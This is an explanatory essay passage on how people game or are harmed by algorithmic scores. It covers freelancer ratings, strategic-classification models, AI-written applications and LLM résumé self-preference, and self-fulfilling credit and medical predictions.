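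Scores now went up or down at the end of a project for no reason freelancers could detect, and the platform offered no appeal. One highly rated freelancer compared the scoring to a class with unknown grading criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers who thought they had worked out the algorithm found that it had changed or seemed to treat others differently.

Some freelancers experimented to see what would raise their scores, and others cut back their activity on the platform, depending on how much they relied on it for work and whether their score had already fallen. According to Gaskell, highly rated freelancers who needed the income tended to experiment if their score had dropped and to hold back if it had not. This makes sense, because someone with an intact score has more to lose from each new project. In Marxist Sociology's *Opaque algorithms are creating an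 invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman adds that some dependent freelancers whose scores had dropped tried to move clients off the platform, at the risk of suspension. Freelancers who relied less on the platform looked for work elsewhere, which, like work moved off the platform, earned the platform nothing.

In an earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), Rahman called this "superstitious reactivity" because freelancers could never verify whether anything they did had affected their score. Interviews at one platform cannot establish how common each response was, but they show that even experienced people who see their score regularly may not learn what it rewards.

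When workers know what affects their scores, they behave much more like the surgeons who avoided risky patients. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022) describes research by Rahman and Lindsey Cameron on workers who knew that customers' star ratings mattered. Drivers cancelled rides when a passenger seemed likely to rate them badly. Freelancers asked trusted clients to split one project into several contracts, each with its own rating, and sometimes abandoned a job unpaid when it was going badly.

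People can also respond to algorithmic scores with enthusiasm. In *When a Bot Scores your Karma*, Lix and Valentine studied a freelance network whose members became intensely engaged with an algorithmic ranking called "karma". Members were helpful and willing to work on the network's behalf. Their engagement faded when the company discontinued the ranking. Lix and Valentine describe such rankings as reducing uncertainty, the opposite of what the freelancers Rahman studied experienced.

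### A direction nobody chose

People respond to what they believe a score rewards, and that belief can be wrong. The caption writers wrote less for human graders, perhaps because they expected people to prefer concise captions. But the human graders rewarded extra length about twice as strongly as GPT-4o did.

The belief that AI favours analytical people can shift a whole population in one direction because so many people share it. If applicants' guesses varied, some would play up their logic and others their warmth, so their mistakes would partly cancel out and the pool as a whole would look much as before. This is roughly what happened among Rahman's freelancers, who had no common theory of the algorithm and responded in different ways.

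Suppose a charity hires counsellors using an AI model that rewards evidence of empathy. When applicants read that an AI will assess them, many assume it prefers analytical skills, so they replace a paragraph about sitting with a grieving client with one about a spreadsheet. Neither the charity nor the vendor wanted this change, and the model gives no credit for it. These applicants now look less suitable than they are, and the best scores may go to people who missed the notice about AI.

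When *U.S. News* changed its formula, law schools had a reason to change their behaviour, but a mistaken belief about AI can change applicants' behaviour regardless of how the model scores them. A popular article about what AI supposedly rewards could change thousands of applications, even though replacing the charity's model might change none. Applicants are also unlikely to discover their mistake, because rejections rarely come with an explanation. The belief may weaken as people get used to chatbots that talk fluently about feelings, but in the American sample, the effect was not clearly smaller among people who used AI more in daily life.

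### What telling people does

These findings can be read as an argument against disclosure. If telling applicants that AI will assess them makes them distort their self-descriptions, then laws that require employers to disclose AI assessment, such as New York City's law on some hiring tools, could make the assessments less accurate. Goergen and his co-authors raise this possibility and suggest remedies ranging from correcting people's beliefs to changing the laws.

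Secrecy would not restore candid answers, however. The same researchers surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based assessment from the software company Equalture, which had not told them who or what would judge them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12). This suggests that an employer that says nothing still gets adjusted answers, without knowing which applicants adjusted them.

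The case for disclosure also depends on more than accuracy. People who don't know that a model scored them can't challenge errors in its data, and outsiders can't examine a system they don't know exists. But Rahman's freelancers knew about their scores and still couldn't contest them or learn from them. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable if it lets people contest their scores, especially when their income depends on the result.

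Much of that loss may come from disclosing too little. Applicants who are told only that an AI will assess their application fall back on popular belief about AI, and a few sentences questioning that belief were enough to remove the effect. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, found something similar with cheating. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it. They earned more for reporting higher numbers but faced a penalty if a check exposed a lie. When they knew how the checking worked, they cheated about as much with a machine checking as with a human. They cheated more with the machine when the rules were ambiguous, and tended either to report honestly or to claim the maximum.

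Full disclosure has a drawback, as the freelance platform found when nearly everyone reached five stars. An employer could instead say which qualities count and which do not, without publishing the weights. According to a review by Katalinić (2025), Rahman's later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*, proposes "episodic transparency", or openness at intervals, and a role for different stakeholders in designing the algorithms. Telling applicants that an assessment rewards judgment and empathy as well as logic would probably do more good than telling them only that it uses AI, provided the claim is true. An employer that bought its score from a vendor may not know whether it is true, and would have to test the model before making the claim.

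## Gaming, real improvement and who pays for the difference

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. But parents who found out could buy books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of gaming.

The model is a game with two moves. The scorer first publishes a rule *f*, which equals 1 for people it accepts and 0 for everyone else. A person with features *x* (say, 50 books) can then change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′), measured against the value of being accepted. The person picks the *x*′ that maximises

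*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

which means changing only when acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The scorer anticipates all this and looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has moved. When each set of features has its own price, as books do, Hardt and colleagues could compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

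### A cut-off of 60

Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100, and those whose true score is at least 60 can do the job. The job is worth 10 to each applicant. Each cosmetic point, which raises the score without any change in ability, costs 0.5. An applicant can therefore buy up to 20 points before the job stops being worth it, and if the cut-off is 60, everyone from 40 upwards gets in. (Assume that people who would just break even go ahead.)

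The employer can then raise the cut-off to 80. An applicant at 59 would have to spend 10.5 to get a job worth 10, so they give up, while an applicant at 60 can just reach the line by spending 10. The employer again hires every qualified applicant and no one else. But the applicant at 60 has spent as much as the job is worth, and the applicant at 70 has spent 5, although both were already qualified.

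Now add a second group, whose members pay 1 per point, perhaps because they can't afford coaching. They can buy only 10 points.

| Cut-off | Who gets in at 0.5 per point | Who gets in at 1 per point |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 and above | 50 and above |
| 70 | 50 and above | 60 and above |
| 80 | 60 and above | 70 and above |

In both columns, the qualified applicants are those at 60 and above, but no single cut-off selects exactly that group. With a cut-off of 80, the employer rejects qualified members of the second group who score between 60 and 70. With a cut-off of 70, it hires unqualified members of the first group. Separate cut-offs would work, but the employer would have to know what each applicant pays to raise their score by a point, and treating groups differently creates legal problems.

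*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" as the least that qualified people would have to spend, on average, to be accepted, whether or not they actually spend it. If the qualified applicants in the example are spread evenly between 60 and 100, the burden at a cut-off of 80 is 2.5 for the first group and 5 for the second. At a cut-off of 60, it is zero for both.

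Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general if it always takes more effort or money to look more likely to succeed. Any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the rule a scorer would choose if nobody gamed also places a higher burden on qualified people. Raising the cut-off widens the gap in that burden between groups if one group needs more effort or money to gain each point, or if its qualified members start with lower scores.

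The second condition holds in American credit data. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones. How much more depends on how hard it is to raise a credit score by one point, which Milli and colleagues had to assume.

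They recommend a cut-off somewhere between the naive one and the most accurate one, depending on what is at stake for each side. They don't conclude that scorers should ignore gaming, because if people game a disaster-relief agency's rule, the agency gives away aid that others need.

Another possibility is to soften the cut-off. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that give each person a probability of acceptance. In the example, the chance of getting the job could rise by 5 percentage points per point, from zero at a score of 50 to certainty at 70. A cosmetic point would then be worth 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody in either group would gain by buying one. The drawback is that luck decides the outcome for anyone who scores between 50 and 70, which an employer might struggle to explain to a rejected applicant who scored 65.

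### When effort counts as improvement

The discussion so far has treated every gain in score as cosmetic, but people who try to raise a score sometimes get better at what it measures. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to distinguish real improvement from cosmetic gains. In their example, a software company uses a model that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, which are public and open to volunteers. If contributing makes people better programmers, rewarding it leads to improvement. If good programmers are just more inclined to contribute, applicants who force themselves to do it gain a line on the CV but no skill. Data on past applicants can look the same in both cases.

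The formal definition compares the population before and after people respond to the rule:

improvement = average quality after the response − average quality before it.

Miller and colleagues say that a scoring rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the quality it is meant to measure, and that any other rule encourages gaming. The second category is slightly too broad, because it includes rules that nobody responds to, but the test is rightly based on the quality itself.

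Rewarding a cosmetic feature can still lead to improvement if improving is the easiest way to change that feature. A language certificate doesn't make anyone fluent, but most people find it easier to learn the language than to fake the exam. If cheating became easy, the same certificate would encourage gaming. Whether a feature is safe to reward therefore depends on whether improving is easier than faking, as well as on whether the feature itself causes improvement, and a new tool can quickly change which is easier.

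Scorers usually don't know which features cause the quality they are scoring. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding this out, which ordinary prediction never requires. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) suggests using people's responses to identify the causes. If applicants respond to the company's model by contributing more, but the new recruits program no better than earlier ones, then contributing probably doesn't make people better programmers. This works only if the company records how well its recruits program.

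Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, assume that the scorer knows which kinds of effort are worthwhile but sees only the results. Their example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. The teacher can still make studying the better choice by counting the two equally. An hour of study then adds 2 points to the final grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating adds 2.7 points, and students will cheat.

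If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weighting would make studying worthwhile, because a student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in their model, such swaps are the only obstacle to encouraging the effort the scorer wants, and that a simple weighted sum is enough when none exists.

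This favours scores built on several features that the same real quality improves, since a cheat has to fake each one separately. Better food brings a restaurant both good reviews and visitors, which it would otherwise have to pay for separately. Chatbots make this protection weaker, because an applicant can use one to polish the cover letter, the CV and the take-home exercise in an evening.

### Monitored drivers and credit builders

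Car insurance provides a fairly clear case of improvement. Some American insurers offer to monitor how customers drive and adjust their premiums accordingly. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of one large insurer between 2012 and 2016 and found that drivers who opted in became 30% safer while monitored. That figure compares their insurance claims during monitoring with those in later periods, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*.

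Safer drivers were also more likely to opt in, but that can't explain why claims were lower during monitoring than afterwards. Drivers couldn't have reduced their claims just by gaming the device, because claims are measured separately from the score. Some may have driven less, which also prevents accidents. But claims rose again once monitoring ended, so the programme seems to have made people drive more carefully only for the few months they were monitored.

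Credit-builder loans are supposed to help people with poor or missing credit histories. St. Louis Community Credit Union, for example, puts $600 in a locked account. The borrower pays about $54 a month for a year, and each payment releases $50. By the end, the borrower has paid $648 and received $600, and credit bureaus have recorded a year of payments as if for an ordinary loan.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested these loans on more than 1,500 members of the credit union who had expressed interest. They told a randomly chosen group to take an online course before getting the loan. Hardly anyone started the course and staff didn't enforce the requirement, but the extra step put people off, and only 12% of that group took the loan, compared with 30% of the others. The researchers compared the two groups and found no average effect on credit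 scores.

That average combines two opposite effects. After six months, the estimated effect was a gain of 15 points for the third of people who had the least instalment borrowing at the start, and a loss of 17 points for the third who had the most. The second group fell behind on payments, probably mostly on loans they already had. Taking on a product to look more reliable had made them less reliable, which is worse than gaming. About 40% of all users made at least one payment on the credit-builder loan more than 30 days late.

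The scores of people who took the loan rose by 11 points relative to those of people in the same group who didn't. Since the loan had no average effect, the borrowers' scores were presumably improving anyway. A lender that looked only at its customers' scores could easily have advertised that the loan caused the 11-point gain. In a working-paper version, Burke and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the loans made credit scores worse at predicting default in some cases.

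### Applications written by AI

Raising the cut-off works only while cosmetic points cost enough to limit how many an applicant can add. If the cost per point in the employer's example falls from 0.5 to 0.05, an applicant can afford 200 points on a 100-point scale, so no cut-off can separate applicants. Chatbots have had roughly this effect on cover letters.

Language models that score résumés may also give an advantage to applicants who used the same model to write theirs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models produce their own versions. The same models then judged the results. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias was between 67% and 82% for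 the major models. Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing over that of LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference for its own.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written résumés. This disadvantages people who write their own, whether out of principle or because they don't know that it matters. Employers can reduce the bias by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by having it vote with smaller models, which cut the preference for AI over human writing by 17% to 63%. The tests used 2024-era models and simulated employers, so the exact figures will have changed.

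The results of a recruitment experiment in Ghana are less bleak. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, worked with a non-profit that hires graduates to teach in deprived rural schools. In 2023, 697 applicants each answered six essay questions. A detector found AI-generated text in at least one essay from 60% of them, but in none of the essays from the year before ChatGPT. GPT-4 and human staff both graded every application against a rubric that the applicants could not see. The researchers then chose at random whether the human grade, GPT-4's grade or the grade of a human who had seen GPT-4's would decide who went on to an in-person assessment.

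The organisation hired 14.9% of applicants when humans decided alone and about 11 percentage points more when GPT-4 decided alone. The in-person assessors didn't know who had graded the essays, so they could not have favoured GPT-4's choices.

However, GPT-4 passed 93% of applicants, compared with 59% for the human graders, so some of the gain may come from hardly screening at all. Comparing roughly the 50 highest-ranked applicants in each arm gives better evidence. In the human-graded arm, 32% of them received an offer, and in the GPT-4 arm they were 17 percentage points more likely to receive one. GPT-4's scores therefore seem to reflect something useful in the essays. Hiring success here means passing the in-person assessment and accepting the job, so it doesn't measure how well the applicants would teach.

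Applicants who used AI did about as well as the rest. In the human-only arm, 20% of those whose whole application was AI-written received offers, against 21% of the others. Human graders gave AI-written essays higher marks at first but grew more sceptical as they read more of them. Graders who could see GPT-4's grade overrode it about 80% of the time when they disagreed with it, and hiring did not clearly improve. Treating AI text as a sign of a weak candidate was probably a mistake in this pool.

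Two studies of the platform Freelancer.com found more damage. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a tool that writes cover letters for some of the platform's workers. Letters became better tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs on the platform instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that employers were willing to pay more for workers with tailored applications before language models arrived but not afterwards. Using an economic model, the paper estimates that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, workers in the top fifth by ability would get hired 19% less often than before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

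Gaming therefore doesn't always destroy the signal. On Freelancer.com, a tailored letter stopped being good evidence of effort, but the content of an application can remain informative, as it apparently did in Ghana. The Ghana result comes from the first hiring round after ChatGPT's release, with a hidden rubric, and it may not last once applicants learn what earns marks. When the content isn't informative, employers can turn to other evidence. But if they rely on work histories, capable newcomers lose the cover letter as a way to show what they can do, and they have no history to replace it.

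### Hiding the rule

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution" to gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot by watching who gets accepted. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Insiders can therefore raise their scores more easily than other people.

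Secrecy can also undermine the scorer's own precautions. The employer who raised the cut-off to 80 expected qualified people to buy the missing points. If it keeps the new cut-off secret and applicants still believe it is 60, a qualified person at 65 sees no reason to do anything and gets rejected, along with every other qualified person below 80. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows more generally that when a scorer defends against fully informed applicants but hides the rule, even a small gap between the real rule and what people believe can cause large errors. An employer that wants secrecy should therefore leave the cut-off at 60 and accept that this cut-off will fail when people find out what it is.

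Publishing all the scoring criteria also has a drawback, because it helps applicants game them. The Ghanaian rubric gave top marks on one question to applicants who illustrated how all three of the organisation's core beliefs resonated with them. Anyone who had seen that line could have pasted it into a chatbot, so hiding it probably reduced gaming.

The best disclosure policy seems to depend on the feature. A scorer loses little by announcing that it rewards careful driving, since the drivers who respond have fewer accidents. It has good reason not to disclose features that are useful for prediction but easy to fake, though it should expect them to become less predictive and shouldn't rely on them heavily. Many scorers can't sort their features this way because they have never tested which ones affect the outcome they are predicting.

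### People who miss the target

In the model, people know the rule, calculate perfectly and move exactly as far as they need to. If real people did this, scores would pile up at the cut-off, with a gap just below it where everyone had moved up. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data often show neither. American lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 on the FICO credit score for their better loans, yet the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset runs smoothly through 620. Restaurants' average ratings on Yelp don't jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, either.

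Perfect gaming occurs when people have full information and full control. The number of students getting each score on New York's high-school exit exams used to jump at the pass mark, because teachers who graded the papers raised marks that fell just short. Students wanted to pass just as much, but they couldn't choose their marks. The jump disappeared after the state reformed its grading.

People may be gaming a score even when the data are smooth. Borrowers may work hard on their credit scores but be unable to land on a chosen number, and different lenders use different cut-offs. The objection matters more for what scorers should do. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that designing a rule for perfect optimisers leads to the highest social burden within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour. The employer that goes to 80 is planning for the worst case, and its caution places a burden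 on qualified applicants.

Their alternative, the noisy-response model, keeps the costs and benefits but assumes each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with random errors that average zero. In the employer's example, some applicants would think the cut-off of 80 was 77 and others 83. Of the qualified people who need extra points to reach 80, about half would aim too low and still miss it after raising their scores. The employer would lose good candidates with such a high cut-off, so the most accurate cut-off is lower, and so is the burden. In simulations, the best cut-off kept falling as people's errors grew.

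This is a better description of people, and it leads to kinder rules. But it still treats mistakes as random noise that cancels out, and applicants who play up their analytical side because they think AI prefers it are all wrong in the same direction. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) goes further by modelling people who may not fully understand the rule or which of their efforts affect which features. To use such a model, a scorer would first have to find out what the people it scores believe.

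## When a low score causes the outcome it predicts

A low score can also harm people who do nothing in response to it. For example, a lender may charge a borrower with a low score a higher interest rate, which can push the borrower into default.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write this process as

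*Y* = *g*(*X*, *Ŷ*, noise).

*Y* is the outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults. *X* is what the scorer knows about the borrower, *Ŷ* is the prediction, and the noise is everything else that affects the outcome, such as a burst pipe. The function *g* describes how these determine the outcome. Ordinary machine learning leaves *Ŷ* out of *g*, on the assumption that predicting a default does not help cause it.

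Suppose a model gives 100 similar borrowers a 20% risk of default, the bank therefore charges them a higher rate, and 20 of them default. Perhaps all 20 would have defaulted even at a lower rate, or perhaps only 12 would have, and the higher payments caused the other eight to default. The bank's records would look the same in both cases, and the model would look perfectly accurate.

More records of the same kind would not help. A typical model always gives the same prediction for the same *X*, so the bank never sees what similar borrowers do at the standard rate. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors proved that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out the effect of such a model's predictions from the data it produces.

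To measure whether a low score causes default, researchers have to separate the score's effect from the effects of the borrower's own traits. Varying the predictions at random would allow this, but regulation keeps lenders from setting interest rates at random. Researchers can also use a cut-off. If a bank charges more below a score of 600, borrowers at 599 and 601 are nearly alike but pay different rates. A third method is possible when the score depends on those traits in a more complicated way than default does. If default would fall in a straight line as income rises, apart from any effect of the score, but the score follows a curve, then any trace of that curve in the defaults must come from the score. This method works only when it is safe to assume the straight line, and that is seldom the case.

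All three methods require the scorer to have kept a record of its predictions, but that record alone is not enough. In simulations based on census data, adding past predictions to a model made its forecasts worse when none of the three conditions held.

A self-fulfilling score may attract no attention until somebody replaces it. In the simplest version of the model,

*Y* = *g*₁(*X*) + *αŶ* + noise,

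where *α* is the strength of the prediction's effect. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and a new model rates some borrowers 10 percentage points safer than the old one did. Their default rate will then fall by 5 points, and a forecast based on the old records will be wrong by that much. While the old model stays in use, the error is zero.

### Fourteen days

When someone applies for a loan, the lender's credit check leaves an inquiry on their credit report, and several inquiries lower their score. Some scores count inquiries made close together as one, so that comparing five offers for one car loan doesn't look like applying for five loans. VantageScore 4.0, a widely used American score, does this for mortgage, car loan and major credit card inquiries made within 14 days, according to the consumer guide *Number of inquiries was a factor in determining the score*.

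*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a scoring rule that treats credit inquiries made within 14 days of each other as one. If one person applies for credit twice, 13 days apart, and another applies twice, 16 days apart, their reports contain the same number of inquiries, but these count as one in the first person's score and two in the second's. Whether the gap is slightly under or slightly over two weeks probably has very little to do with how reliable a borrower is, so if default jumps at the 14-day line, the likely cause is the score. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, would mislead if careful borrowers knew the rule and hurried to apply before the deadline.

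One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. The default rate did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier black marks on their reports. Duarte and Fonseca conclude that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with black marks. For example, if low scorers in that group default 10 percentage points more often than high scorers, the scores account for at least 1.3 of those points.

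A 3.2-percentage-point rise in default is large for a five-point drop in score. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) studied Americans who had been through bankruptcy and found that a nine-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points in default risk. At that rate, five points would normally signal less than 2 percentage points of extra risk, whatever the cause. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the definitions of default may differ too. Still, either the 3.2 figure is somewhat high or the drop mattered most to borrowers for whom five points decided whether they got a loan. The second explanation would also fit the lack of any effect on people with clean records, who presumably still get decent offers after losing five points.

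The 13% figure may leave out part of the problem. Lenders also read the report itself, and a missed payment there can raise someone's interest rate whatever their score. The 14-day comparison holds the report fixed, so it cannot measure this effect.

Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* also describes some supporting evidence from an online lending marketplace, in work by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth. A regulatory change in March 2020 altered credit ratings there independently of how risky the borrowers were, and the rating itself affected default.

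Changing a credit report does not always change what happens to the borrower. In April 2023 the American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts below $500 that had gone to collectors. In *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) compared people just above and just below that line and found no evidence of benefit over two years. Medical debts added very little information to credit scoring models, so deleting them probably changed few lending decisions.

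### What a scorer would want

Duarte and Fonseca show that whether a scorer has reason to limit self-fulfilling defaults depends on how it measures success. It does if the goal is accurate forecasts, but not if the goal is to separate defaulters from non-defaulters, because the defaults its score causes then count in its favor.

Suppose a lender rates 100 borrowers good and 100 poor, and its forecasts are correct on average. If the ratings have no effect on anyone, 20 of the poorly rated borrowers default, and the lender forecasts a 20% default rate for that group. If the poor rating itself pushes ten more of them into default, the lender forecasts 30%, which is also correct.

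| | Defaults among those rated good | Defaults among those rated poor | Average squared forecast error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating has no effect | 5 | 20 | 0.104 | 0.67 |
| Rating causes ten defaults | 5 | 30 | 0.129 | 0.72 |

AUC, a standard measure of separation, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse rating than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. It goes up because the extra defaults all fall among people already rated poor. The forecast error goes up too, since it is harder to say who will default in a group where 30% do than in one where 20% do. (Above 50% this reverses, because near-certain defaults are easy to forecast.)

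The lender loses money on the ten extra defaults, so it has a reason to want fewer of them. A vendor that sells the score doesn't bear that loss. If its customers compare scores by AUC, the more harmful score will look better.

### Bad credit and jobs

A poor credit record might also make default more likely by costing someone a job. Economists have found this effect in Sweden but not in the United States.

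Swedish credit registries flag anyone who has defaulted on a debt. Before October 2003 they removed the flag on 31 December of the third year after the default, and from then on they removed it exactly three years after the default. A person who defaulted at the start of February 2000 therefore carried the flag for three years and eight months, while a person who defaulted a year later carried it for three years. The change made no difference for people who defaulted in late autumn. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) compares these groups before and after their flags disappeared, and estimates that an extra year with the flag reduces employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000.

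The effect per year is less certain than the effect of the rule change. In their 2016 working paper, Bos and colleagues reported that the share of people in work all year rose by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%, when the flag disappeared only about five and a half months sooner.

Employers' reactions to the flag, rather than a shortage of credit, seem to explain the lower employment. Swedish lenders can see how many defaults a person has had, but employers see only the flag. After the flag disappeared, people with many past defaults got more credit and people with few did not, yet both groups gained about equally in employment. Bos and her co-authors infer that the flag unfairly harmed the more creditworthy, whom employers could not tell apart from the rest. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the evidence, because people with one default may differ from people with six in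 how much they want to borrow or work.

The American study used bankruptcy records. Credit bureaus remove the record of a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which people repay part of their debts under a plan, after seven years. They keep the record of a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts in exchange for assets, for ten. Dobbie and his co-authors could therefore compare people whose record was removed after seven years with people whose record remained. Removal raised credit scores by nine points, and within three years credit card limits had grown by $1,328, or almost half. Employment hardly changed, and the researchers had tax records on about 3.5 million people, which let them rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points.

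They also tested whether an old bankruptcy is useful information for an employer. Among people with similar credit scores, those whose bankruptcy flag had recently disappeared were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card over the next three years than people who had never filed. But they were about as likely to keep their job as other workers in the same industry with similar starting pay, so the flag would not have helped an employer predict who would stay.

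Both results can be right. Dobbie and colleagues think they differ mainly because financial trouble is more unusual in Sweden. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 20.8% of American households were late on a debt payment, while 0.6% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7% on another loan. The measures are not identical, but a black mark clearly singles a person out more in Sweden. The Swedish marks were also three years old, not seven, and the people who carried them were pawnshop customers on the edge of the labour market, with little else to show an employer. The share of employers who check credit records doesn't seem to explain the difference, since 47% of American firms did so in the survey that the Swedish study cites.

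The American result is weak evidence about the effect of a recent default, which employers may take more seriously. Eleven American states have restricted employers' credit checks, and studies of those bans could provide better evidence, but their findings conflict. One found job gains in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, and another found that black workers became less likely to find jobs. Many of the bans also came around the Great Recession, which makes their effects hard to isolate.

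An AI hiring score may have more influence than an old bankruptcy. American employers could weigh a bankruptcy against an applicant's CV and interview, but recruiters may never open the CV of someone with a low score.

### The accurate model that harms patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model of six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour and then treats only the patients whom the model expects to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats the people who gain nothing and turns away the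 people it could have helped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treats everyone, 70 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones survive six months. When it stops treating those with fast tumours, only 30 of them survive that long. Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant partly to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that seems futile. Sometimes the treatment is futile, but when it would have helped, doctors may never find out, because the patients who could have benefited didn't receive it.

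A rising AUC can also be good news. In the simple case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, where the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, what a change in AUC means depends on which of these it did and on whom it treats now:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
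| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that starts giving heart drugs to high-risk patients is in the top row. If the drugs work, those patients have fewer heart attacks, so their outcomes look more like those of lower-risk patients and AUC falls. A manager who switched the model off because of the lower AUC would be removing a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

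Calibration is more revealing. A model is calibrated if its percentages come true, so that half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. A model that is still perfectly calibrated after a year in use has therefore not helped anyone. In the radiotherapy example, the 50% chance the model gave patients with fast tumours was correct while they received radiation, but 30% survived after the hospital stopped giving it to them.

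Credit scorers could use this test only if they had data from before the score affected anyone. Lenders have used scores for decades, and a new score is trained on data from borrowers whose interest rates an older score helped to set. The new score can be well calibrated from the start and remain so, because its percentages already include the harm. The hospital would lose its warning sign in the same way if it retrained the model, because the new version would predict 30%.

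The proof also covers only simple models with a single yes-or-no feature. In practice, calibration can fail for many reasons, such as a change in the kind of patients a hospital admits. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't have it.

### Warnings that are supposed to be wrong

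Like forecasts of hospital readmission, early warnings about pupils who may drop out of school should defeat themselves, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out.

Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including race and family income, to predict whether children of roughly middle-school age would finish high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes how schools received a list of pupils twice a year, with a colour beside each name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

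*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. The system sorted pupils accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

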